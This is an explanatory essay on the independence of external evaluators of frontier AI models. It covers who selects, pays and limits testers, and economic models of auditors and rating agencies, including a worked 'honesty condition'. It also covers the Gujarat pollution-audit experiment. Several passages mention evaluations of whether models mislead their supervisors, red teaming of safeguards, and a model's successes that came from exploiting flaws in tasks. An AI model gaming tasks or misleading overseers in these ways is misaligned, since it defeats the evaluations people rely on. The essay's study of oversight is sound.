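# Incentives and independence in third-party testing of AI models

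## What external testing of AI models is, and what makes a tester independent

External (or third-party) testing of an AI model is testing by an organisation other than the company that built it. Companies that build the most capable models test them before release, and since about 2023 a small number of nonprofits, firms and government institutes have tested some of these models too. These external evaluators might test whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, or whether it misleads the people who supervise it.

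In September 2026 President Trump unveiled a document in which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged, among other voluntary steps, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. How independent an evaluator is depends on the terms of its work. Usually the company chooses the evaluator and decides how much of the model it may examine, and sometimes the company also pays for the evaluation. An evaluator in that position may still do honest work, but it has reasons to be lenient.

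### Models, developers and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. The developer is the company that trained the model or greatly extended what it can do. A bank that uses someone else's model for its website's chatbot is not a developer in this sense.

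An evaluation is a test or structured assessment of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. In the simplest kind, the evaluator gives the model a long list of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme that experts wrote. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes several more laborious kinds in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The model may have to break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Specialists may try to get past its safeguards, which is known as red teaming. Researchers may also compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only a search engine.

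A pre-release evaluation is any of these carried out before the public can use the model, while the developer can still add safeguards, retrain the model or hold it back. UK AISI estimates that a light round of automated tests, with checking and reporting, takes one to two weeks, and that the most thorough kind of evaluation takes several weeks.

All this leaves a lot to the tester's judgement. A score depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance by adjusting its instructions, tools and computing budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test in which UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. In another of OpenAI's examples, METR, a nonprofit that studies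 whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, first measured GPT-5.4 as able to complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. The figure fell to about 6 hours after METR's staff excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tasks. An evaluator who wanted to please a developer could usually do so without lying, by stopping the elicitation early, and few outsiders could tell.

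### Who tests, and why developers let outsiders in

AI developers do most testing themselves. Their staff know the model best and have the most access to it, but they work for a company that wants to release it. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence complained that companies write their own tests and then grade themselves (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024).

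A hired outsider, who may be unpaid, works by agreement with the developer, often on a model that is not yet public. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks for a fair market fee (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). METR takes no fee.

Other testers are outsiders nobody hired, such as a university group that buys access to a released model like any other customer. METR occasionally works this way too. These testers can publish what they like, but they see only the finished product with its safeguards on, and they lack the legal protections that software security researchers have won. A government institute has public money and can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and attackers, but it still needs the developer's cooperation to get an unreleased model.

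UK AISI gives four general reasons for independent evaluation. First, outsiders can verify a company's claims, and the public has more reason to trust evaluators without a conflict of interest, including in their choice of which risks to examine. Second, outside evaluators help the developer, who can fix a safeguard after learning how a particular attack beat it. Third, the science of evaluation improves when more groups work on it. Fourth, governments get early warning of developments in AI. However, UK AISI judged the science too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

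The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of frontier developers, describes three functions of external assessment, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, an outsider checks the developer's own tests, for instance by rerunning one in which the model fell just short of a danger threshold. In robustness, the outsider uses different methods to see whether the safety claim still holds. In supplementation, the outsider provides expertise or extra staff. A biosecurity expert who designs a test for a developer's internal use is close to being a consultant, so independence matters little. The other two functions are worth little to the public unless the assessor is independent. The Forum would give assessors less independence than UK AISI would. It lets them choose the methods of an open-ended assessment, but developers decide when and how deeply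 to involve them, based on what the developers expect to be most informative. It also insists that external assessment complements internal safety work and does not replace it.

Unlike an evaluation, an audit checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Suppose a developer has promised to monitor every AI agent that its staff use. Questioning the model won't show whether the company kept that promise. An auditor has to read the logs, interview the staff and compare the findings with the text of the promise. People outside the field easily confuse the two, and METR published the post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to correct them, describing its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots without formal commitments on access.

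### Five questions about independence

Independence is the tester's freedom to choose methods, reach an unwelcome conclusion and report it without losing money, access or future work. Nobody can observe that freedom directly. The terms of an arrangement are easier to see, and five questions bring out most of what matters in them:

1. Who selects the tester?
2. Who pays it?
3. Who decides what it may see?
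4. Who decides what it may publish?
5. What happens to it after a bad verdict, or a wrong one?

Who selects the tester matters because a developer with several evaluators to choose from can shop for a tester, choosing or replacing one according to how favourable its verdict is likely to be, without asking anyone to change a finding. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were choosing their own reviewers, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

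Payment is the more familiar worry about independence. Under the developer-pays model, the company under test selects and pays its tester. Payment can also come in kind. METR accepts no money from AI companies but makes heavy use of free tokens from them, and says so publicly.

Whoever controls a tester's access can limit what the tester finds. UK AISI asks for a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and talks with the developer's own testers. Time is also a form of access. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Under the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, at least twenty are often necessary.

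Many developers want a redaction right, a contractual power to remove specified kinds of information from a report before it is published. Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason for one, but a company's secrets can overlap with the facts that bear on risk, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. SecureBio tries to address this in its published rules, which let a developer point out confidential business information for removal but give it no authority to cut unfavourable results.

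The fifth question has two parts because a tester can be too harsh or too lenient, and harshness is more likely to be penalized. A developer sees a harsh report immediately and can take its next model to another tester. A lenient mistake may never come to light, or may emerge only long afterwards, when it is hard to establish what a careful tester would have seen. Accreditation might balance the penalties, since a lenient tester could lose it, but the Frontier Model Forum described it in 2025 as still at an early stage, and the threat of losing it doesn't affect testers who aren't accredited.

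Individual evaluators can also have ties to developers. Elizabeth Barnes, who heads METR, kept shares in OpenAI from an earlier job there and has described how hard it was to dispose of them. Chances to sell were infrequent, and OpenAI did not allow staff to donate the shares, so in 2021 Barnes made a binding pledge to give away 80% of the holding. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation. Conflicts over later jobs are harder to police, because people cannot declare an offer they have not yet received. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

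### An invented contract

Suppose a developer, Northgate, talks to three evaluators and chooses Fenwick, a nonprofit with an annual budget of $2 million. Northgate will pay $400,000 for each model that Fenwick tests, whatever the result, and it expects to release three models a year. Fenwick gets ten working days to test each model with its safeguards turned on. Northgate may remove confidential information from the report and decides what is confidential. Either side may end the arrangement after any model. Nobody at Fenwick owns shares in Northgate or has ever worked there.

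The answer to each of the first four questions is Northgate, and the answer to the fifth is no better, even though a register of interests would show no conflicts for Fenwick. Northgate supplies $1.2 million a year, or 60% of Fenwick's income. If a harsh verdict raises the chance of losing that work from 10% to 40%, it costs Fenwick an expected $360,000 over the next year, nearly the fee for a whole evaluation. Fenwick faces no comparable loss from a verdict that is too kind, because nobody repeats its tests.

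Apollo Research and SecureBio both sensibly refuse work in which payment depends on the outcome, and Fenwick's contract meets that standard. But Fenwick is still under pressure to please Northgate in order to win the next contract. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small and so vulnerable to dependence on the companies whose products they evaluate. A three-year contract that Northgate could not cancel would do more for Fenwick's independence than any further declaration about shares.

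Even a tester that takes no fee depends on the developer if its access rests on goodwill. METR had no fee at stake in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents inside four developers, but it wrote in a footnote that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the exercise. Companies could withdraw without public notice. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report.

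### When testing is a formality

Testing can also be a formality, no matter who does it. This happens when a test is carried out and reported but could not realistically have changed the verdict, the product or the release. A test that could have changed any one of these is more than a formality. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. The developers still released the models, but the tests had changed the product.

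A clean result doesn't by itself show that a model is sound, because an inadequate test can produce one too. It helps to know whether the tester had enough access to find a fault, whether any result would have counted as a failure, and whether there was still time to act on the findings. Fenwick's ten days would be a formality if Northgate had already fixed its launch for the morning after they ended and had no rule about which findings would postpone it.

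Whether a report has any effect is a separate matter from the tester's independence. Even a wholly independent report changes nothing if the developer can ignore it without consequence, and a dependent tester can be very useful to a developer that wants to know its model's faults. Developers often do want to know, for instance when a fault would drive customers away. They are less interested when the harm would fall on strangers or the finding would delay a launch, which is also when the public has most reason to want a tester who can resist pressure from the developer.

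### Experts and outsiders

The obvious remedy is to use only testers with no connection to the developers, but that shrinks an already small pool. People who combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity are scarce, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and many of those who understand frontier models best gained their expertise at the companies that make them. Barnes is one example. Another is Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, who worked on policy at OpenAI before founding AVERI, an institute that argues for outside audits, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported. AI companies still compete for these people after they leave. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes named the soaring pay at AI companies as a constraint on METR's hiring.

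An evaluator that barred all former employees of developers would be more independent, but its tests would quite possibly be weaker. A tester who fails to draw out a model's full abilities makes it look less capable than it is, so on tests for dangerous abilities an incompetent tester can produce the same reassuring report as a compliant one. Help from the developer improves the tests but makes the evaluator more reliant on the developer. OpenAI, for example, now gives evaluators guidance on getting the strongest performance out of its models. A large consulting firm can survive the loss of one client, but its size doesn't guarantee independence. NPR reported that Accenture, whose staff are to work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators with employee-like access, also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

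Several kinds of evidence help show how much these pressures matter. Economic models show the direction of an incentive's effect, given assumptions about what testers want, but not its size. Experiments that change who pays and assigns the tester can measure that size, though so far they have been done only in other industries. Data from established inspection markets cover far more cases, but with less certainty about cause. Accident investigations show in detail how a particular approval went wrong, but provide little information about the approvals that went right. Contracts and disclosures from AI evaluators are the most direct evidence about AI, though much of it comes from the parties themselves.

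## What economic models predict when the tested company pays the tester

Economists built most of the theory of paid testers around auditors, who check a company's accounts, and credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond is to default. In both industries, the party being examined normally chooses and pays the examiner. The models reduce these arrangements to a few quantities, mainly how much a tester loses by being honest and how much it would lose if it were caught lying.

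### Finding a fault and reporting it

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the probability, as assessed by the market, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. This is the probability of discovering a breach multiplied by the probability of reporting it once discovered. An auditor that finds 90% of faults but reports only half of those it finds therefore reports 45% of all faults, the same share as an auditor that finds half and reports 90% of those. Discovery depends mostly on the auditor's skill, effort and access, while reporting depends on its independence.

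Future fees weaken the second part. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out DeAngelo's reasoning. An auditor's first year with a client is expensive because it has to learn the business, and later years are cheaper. Rival auditors therefore bid below cost for the first year, expecting to recover the loss from later fees. The winning auditor can recover it only by keeping the client, and the client can threaten to leave. An AI evaluator that has spent months fitting its tools to one developer's internal systems is in much the same position.

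DeAngelo argued that large auditors should be more independent than small ones because they have more to lose. An auditor that bends the rules for one client risks losing its other clients if they find out, so the profits it expects from them act as a "collateral bond". An auditor with a hundred equal clients risks losing ninety-nine to please one, while an auditor with two risks losing only one.

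Simunic and Stein objected to this argument because nobody had shown that auditors' learning was significant, and because DeAngelo was vague about why a larger bond should make an auditor better at discovering faults. Later evidence also suggests that size alone doesn't produce quality. Christensen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *The Audit Quality Effects of Small Audit Firm Mergers in the United States*, found that quality fell after small audit firms merged, as measured by the deficiencies inspectors identified and by audit fees. Francis once thought that differences between firms mattered most, but later looked to offices, partners and audit teams to explain quality. A partner whose career depends on one client may have little personal stake in the firm's bond.

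### The honesty condition

A short piece of algebra captures the tester's choice. Suppose a tester has found a fault that ought to fail a model, and nobody else knows. Call the value of its business W if it passes the model and the lie never comes out. If it reports the fault, it loses future work worth R, which leaves W − R. If it hides the fault, there is a probability p that someone exposes the false pass, and exposure costs the tester L. On average that leaves W − pL. Reporting is the better choice when W − R is greater than W − pL, which simplifies to:

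**p × L > R**

Suppose the developer pays $5 million a year and would otherwise have kept paying for ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, R, the present value of those payments, is about $31 million. If a false pass has a 5% chance of exposure, L must exceed about $614 million for honesty to be more profitable, and few small testers own close to that much.

These figures are illustrative, and the result moves a lot with the assumptions:

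| Assumption | R ($ million) | p | L must exceed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing the model loses the client for certain | 30.7 | 5% | 614 |
| As above, but only 20% of the fee is profit | 6.1 | 5% | 123 |
| Failing the model raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points | 9.2 | 5% | 184 |
| Loss of the client is certain, but exposure is likelier | 30.7 | 20% | 154 |
| Future work does not depend on the verdict | 0 | 5% | 0 |

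The second row is closer to DeAngelo's measure, which counts only what the tester earns from a client above the costs it would avoid by dropping that client. For a small nonprofit, the full fee may be the better measure, since losing it could mean laying off staff. Fenwick, the invented evaluator with a $2 million budget, would lose an expected $360,000 over the next year by giving a harsh verdict. At p = 5%, Fenwick is better off financially being honest only if exposure would cost it more than $7.2 million, over three times its annual budget.

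For comparison with the 5% figure, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of corporate misreporting, or 17%, according to Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018). Auditors were probably not complicit in all of those cases, so the rate for guilty auditors could be higher. But the count includes only misreporting that came to light, so the rate across all misreporting could be lower. The commission was also significantly less likely to charge the largest audit firms, possibly because their audits are better. But if regulators are just more lenient with them, p is lower for the firms whose L is highest, and DeAngelo's bond is weaker than it appears.

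The same condition also gives the chance of exposure needed for a tester to have a financial reason to be honest. If the tester can lose at most $50 million and has $31 million of future work at stake, that chance must be above 61%. If it can lose at most $30 million, even certain exposure is not enough. Back-checks, in which someone else repeats a sample of the tests, can therefore greatly strengthen the incentive to be honest, but they have very little effect on a tester without enough to lose.

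Reducing R encourages honesty in both rich and poor testers. If the developer cannot reward or punish the tester for its verdict, R is zero, and even a small risk of exposure makes honesty the better choice. Random assignment brings R to zero if later work is also allocated without regard to the verdict. Researchers tried a version of it on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. A long contract that the developer cannot cancel also lowers R, though R rises again as renewal approaches.

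An R of zero does nothing, however, for the first half of DeAngelo's definition, because a tester that gets the same money whatever it finds can save effort by not looking very hard. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model an extreme case in which a rating agency receives its fee upfront, better analysis costs it money, and no contract can specify how good the analysis must be. The agency then does the minimum, which in their model is no better than a coin toss, and an issuer (the company or bank selling the bond) who foresees this won't hire it. They conclude that upfront payment needs to come with outside oversight of the agency's methods.

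### Shopping among honest testers

None of this requires a developer to choose among several verdicts. If it can, testing may fail even when every tester is scrupulously honest.

Suppose a model is bad and each of four testers, working independently, has an 80% chance of failing it. A single assigned tester would pass the model by mistake 20% of the time. If the developer may instead try all four and publish whichever result it likes, the chance that all four fail the model is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the developer has a 59% chance of getting at least one pass, even though no tester has lied or been lenient.

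A published pass is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the developer picked it from several testers' results. Suppose that half of all models are bad and that testers always pass the good ones. The chance that a model is bad is about 17% after a pass from one assigned tester, but about 37% after a pass that the developer picked from four testers' results. Readers can correct for this if they know about the other three testers. If they have heard of only one, they will think the model much safer than it is.

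Shopping raises a bad model's chance of passing by more when the tests are less accurate. If each tester catches a bad model 95% of the time, shopping raises the chance of a pass from 5% to 19%. If each catches it only 60% of the time, the chance rises from 40% to 87%. Skreta and Veldkamp used this effect in 2009 to explain a puzzle about the financial crisis. Issuers had been paying for credit ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not explain why ratings had become inflated only recently. They argued that assets had grown more complex. Agencies largely agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by asking several of them. When an asset is hard to assess, honest opinions vary more, and the most favourable one can be far from the truth. Tests of frontier models look more like the second case, because their results vary with the computing budget and the tester's skill.

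The four-tester example overstates the danger in one respect, because testers who use the same methods tend to miss the same faults. If their errors were identical, the developer would gain nothing by shopping. Greater variety among testers is otherwise good, but it makes shopping more profitable unless the developer has to publish every result. If it does, at least one published failure would be almost certain, because all four testers in the example would miss the bad model only 0.16% of the time.

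Bolton and colleagues recommend upfront fees for credit ratings and compulsory disclosure of every rating that an issuer pays for. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three main agencies to agree to upfront fees for their initial analysis. In Bolton and colleagues' model, upfront fees remove an agency's reason to inflate a rating, but an issuer can still hide a rating it dislikes. Compulsory disclosure would mostly prevent this. It would not help if an issuer sounds out the agencies informally or goes straight to one it knows is generous, because then there is no bad rating to disclose.

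### When reputation is enough

Testers usually answer such worries by pointing to their reputation. A tester that nobody trusts has nothing to sell, so it should protect its reputation without anyone forcing it to. Economic models support this argument to some extent, and they differ mostly over how far it holds.

In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) asks when a certifier will refuse bribes. In the model, producers come to market one after another, each with a product whose quality only the producer knows. The certifier can measure the quality and announce it, or take a bribe and announce the top grade. Buyers learn the quality by using the product, and they never again believe a certifier that has lied. The certifier stays honest if the profits it expects from future certificates are worth more than one bribe today, so it must be patient enough and the business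 must be profitable enough.

In the simplest version, where testing costs nothing and the bribe reaches the certifier in full, Strausz's formulas imply that to stay honest, the certifier must value a dollar in the next period at 85 cents or more today. Honesty is easiest to sustain at a fee somewhat above the one an ordinary profit-seeking monopolist would charge, so a low fee is a warning sign in this model. When certification is expensive, some decent producers go without it. Uncertified products are then better on average and sell for more, so the worst producer gains less from a false certificate and will offer a smaller bribe.

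Strausz's model also helps explain why a company's own promise might be less credible than an outsider's. A certifier that serves many producers has all their future business to lose, but can collect a bribe from only one at a time. In the simplest version, if the market has at least three producers, an outside certifier can stay honest at a level of patience at which producers vouching for themselves could not.

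*Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) makes a broader case for reputation, using a model in which it keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them. Company auditing is perhaps the most encouraging real example of a client-paid market. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) found that rates of material misstatement at US public companies have been low since 2007 relative to a common risk threshold of 5%. It estimated the market value lost around the disclosure of such errors at about 0.025% of the market's annual average. Its measure counts only accounts that companies later corrected, so it would miss errors that nobody found.

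In the model in *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), reputation disciplines a rating agency only when a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and when its reputation is good enough it inflates ratings every time. An agency can spend years earning trust through accurate ratings and then profit from false ones, because a false rating is worth most when people believe it. This is a problem for anyone who would choose an AI evaluator on its record alone. The need for other income also matters for specialist evaluators, which have perhaps half a dozen frontier developers as possible clients and little other business to protect.

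Strausz's main model leaves this pressure out. Each producer in it sells one product and leaves, so a certifier loses no repeat business by failing that product, whereas an AI developer comes back with another model within months. The difference matters for Strausz's remark about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that separated accounting from consulting after the collapse of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Strausz suggests that the law may have made auditors easier to corrupt by reducing an honest auditor's future income. Under the honesty condition, this is right for consulting income from *other* clients, which is part of L because exposure would put it at risk. But if the client under audit can withdraw its own consulting business after a bad verdict, that income is part of R. Accenture's separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools would likewise belong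 in R if Anthropic could end it over an unwelcome finding.

Concern for its reputation may keep a rating agency honest in ordinary years but not in a boom. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, point out that the value of a reputation varies with fee income, default rates and the labour market for analysts. Bolton and colleagues likewise expect ratings to be more inflated in a boom, when defaults are rare and more investors take ratings at face value. These investors, whom they call "trusting", include pension fund managers whose pay barely depends on how the investment turns out. In the honesty condition, a boom raises R and lowers p. Bolton and colleagues also expect an agency to be softest on its largest and most regular customers.

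### More testers or fewer

The models give little support for having many competing testers, even though competition seems desirable because no developer would depend on a single tester and bad testers would lose business to good ones.

Competition weakens a tester's incentive to be honest by dividing up the future business it would lose if caught cheating. Suppose a false pass would earn a tester $5 million, the chance of exposure is 5%, and all future testing in an industry is worth $200 million in profit. A sole tester would face an expected loss of $10 million from cheating, so it stays honest. Four equal testers would each have $50 million to lose and face an expected loss of only $2.5 million, so each has a reason to cheat. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards a natural monopoly, because the lowest price at which a certifier can be trusted is possible only if one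 certifier serves the whole market.

Testers who are short of work may also compete on leniency. *Contagious Deregulation*, a study of grant audits, found that auditors did so after a reform cut demand for their work, and that giving a negative audit was costly to the auditor. An auditor with little work ahead has a higher R in the honesty condition because it can't easily replace a lost client.

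Bolton and colleagues compare one rating agency with two and find that one is usually better, even if both agencies tell the truth. Two agencies will sometimes disagree about whether a bond is good or bad. The issuer then buys only the good rating, so investors don't benefit from the second opinion. Trusting investors overpay, and more careful investors stay out of a market they might otherwise have joined.

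Two competing agencies can, however, sometimes leave the public better off than a monopolist. An issuer gains more from its first good rating than from its second, so a monopolist can charge more for an inflated rating than either of two rivals could. If that difference is large enough, the rivals report honestly where the monopolist would have inflated. This result requires that few investors are trusting and that the second rating adds little information, and it disappears when Bolton and colleagues calculate the cost of a lost reputation from the agency's future profits.

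Competition does harm here because customers can choose which results count, and a rule can take away that choice. If issuers had to buy ratings from both agencies, they could not shop for the more favorable one, neither agency could win customers by inflating their ratings, and investors would have two sets of information. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, this works better than free competition. The equivalent for AI would be several evaluators whose number the developer doesn't control and whose reports are all published.

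Taking the decision to test away from the developer altogether has a drawback. Stahl and Strausz (2012) argue in *Certification in Concentrated Markets* that sellers should initiate certification, because a seller who volunteers for a test reveals something by volunteering, while a test requested by the buyer serves only as an inspection. Their comparison holds other things equal, but a tester's honesty may well depend on who hires it. Still, their argument is a reason to let the developer decide whether to seek a test and have someone else choose the tester.

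### Rare, late and very large failures

All these models depend on people discovering wrong verdicts. In Strausz's model, buyers learn a product's quality by using it. Bolton and colleagues go further and assume that when a bond defaults, investors can tell for certain whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. They call this assumption "somewhat extreme", but without something like it, concern for reputation would do little to keep an agency honest.

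For a dangerous AI model, p is the chance that the fault causes harm, somebody notices the harm and traces it to the model, and an investigator then shows that the tester knew. If each of those four steps has an even chance, p is about 6%. If the fault would cause harm only once in a thousand releases, p cannot exceed 0.1%, and L would have to be more than $30 billion in the ten-year example.

Delayed exposure makes the problem worse. If exposure comes eight years after the verdict, a tester that discounts at 10% a year gives it less than half as much weight, and the $614 million in the first example becomes about $1.3 billion. The people who made the decision may also have left by then.

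L is also capped, because a tester cannot lose more than it owns, however much damage its mistake does. If a false pass contributes to a disaster costing $50 billion and the tester owns $20 million, L is $20 million. At p = 5%, the expected loss is $1 million, compared with $31 million in future fees. Raising legal damages above the value of the tester's assets does not increase L, which is one reason some proposals would have an insurer back the tester.

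Making testers more liable might even backfire. Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, modelled competing certifiers who sometimes make honest mistakes. When organisations needed a certificate at almost any price, as they would if the law required one, making certifiers more liable reduced how much outsiders could trust certificates. Making the organisations themselves liable for false statements strongly deterred them and increased trust. This result supports keeping the developer responsible for its safety claims even after a tester has approved them.

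For reputation to keep a tester strict, someone with power over the tested company must also distinguish strict testers from lenient ones. Investors have that power over companies that issue bonds. If they stop trusting a rating agency, its ratings become worthless to issuers, who stop paying for them. It is less clear who would have this role in AI testing. A chatbot's customers may care little whether it could help a stranger make a weapon, and a developer could keep using a discredited evaluator unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer objected.

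These models mostly treat testers as businesses, yet several AI evaluators are nonprofits whose staff took the job because they worry about the technology. They may report a fault even when the condition implies that doing so would leave them worse off. But they could still lose their access, and may sincerely believe that keeping it does more good than one blunt report. The value they place on access is easy to include in R but much harder to estimate, and the algebra doesn't show how many testers would give way.

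## Experiments that changed who pays and assigns the tester

The best measurement of how much testers favour the companies that pay them comes from pollution auditing in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in which the researchers and the state's regulator changed who chose and paid the auditor at about half of the factories in the sample. Other technicians then remeasured the same pollutants so the researchers could check the auditors' reports. Laboratory experiments have also found that people who work for one side often favour it without realising.

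### Audits that nobody trusted

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for failing to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by ordering outside audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. From 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor's team spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

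Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the system had safeguards against conflicts of interest. Team members needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate, and the board could void its reports on other plants.

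Prices suggest that many plants were buying audit reports that were not based on proper measurements. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200 at the time, and plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average. In their report to the funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated that a proper audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees. Textile plants, which made up most of the sample, were at the top of that range. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

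By then the audits were largely a formality. The board gave the reports little more than a cursory review because it thought them unreliable. Industry unsuccessfully challenged the audit requirement in court, arguing that the board never followed up on the reports.

### What the experiment changed

In the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, 473 plants had to use private audit firms, and the sample included all of them. The researchers randomly chose 233 to enter a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed in the old one. The new system differed in four ways.

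The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Research grants funded the pool, so the trial did not test one that the plants paid into. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which readings it would cover.

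The fourth change, which tied pay to accuracy, came only in the second year. The researchers scored each auditor on the gap between its readings and the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced repeat measurements at a sample of plants in the old system. The auditors there had not expected these checks, and the results did not affect their pay.

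### More truthful reports and less pollution

The effect of the old system is clearest in readings of suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, a range that contained only 19% of back-check readings. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who was only shielding polluters would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so some auditors seem to have written down a safe number without measuring anything.

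Under the old system, about 56% of back-check readings across all pollutants were within the limit, but auditors reported a share about 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or roughly 80%.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, by back-checkers | 19% | 14% |
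| Excess of reported over real compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average gap between audit and back-check, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the first row shows. In a typical year, about 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit, often without punishment, and the new system did not significantly change that.

Duflo and colleagues found that the same audit firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. They could compare each firm with itself because 9 firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. This comparison helps address the possibility that better auditors volunteered for the new system because it paid more.

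Six months after the last audit visits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

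The share of readings within the legal limit rose by under 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The rise was small because most of the plants that cleaned up had been so far over the limit that they remained above it. It makes sense that these plants responded, given how the board punished violations. Plants less than 50% over the limit faced a closure warning or disconnection of their utilities in under 10% of cases, while those at more than ten times the limit did so in over 70%. An accurate report was therefore a serious threat mainly to the worst polluters.

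### Which change mattered

Duflo and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all four and the sample was too small to test each one alone. Reported pollution at these plants had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump in the old system. That suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, unless something else changed for those plants at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests back-checks also helped, since auditors who had recently had one became more accurate at plants in the old system, where they had previously thought themselves safe.

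Extra income alone does not explain the results, because firms that worked under both systems had the extra money when they wrote either kind of report.

The researchers argue that the parts support one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. And if the fee did not cover the laboratory work, an assigned auditor would still be tempted to skip it. In terms of the honesty condition, assignment reduced what an auditor lost by reporting honestly, and back-checks raised the chance that a false report would be caught. The trial is therefore good evidence for the whole package but weak evidence for any single part, including a central fee pool.

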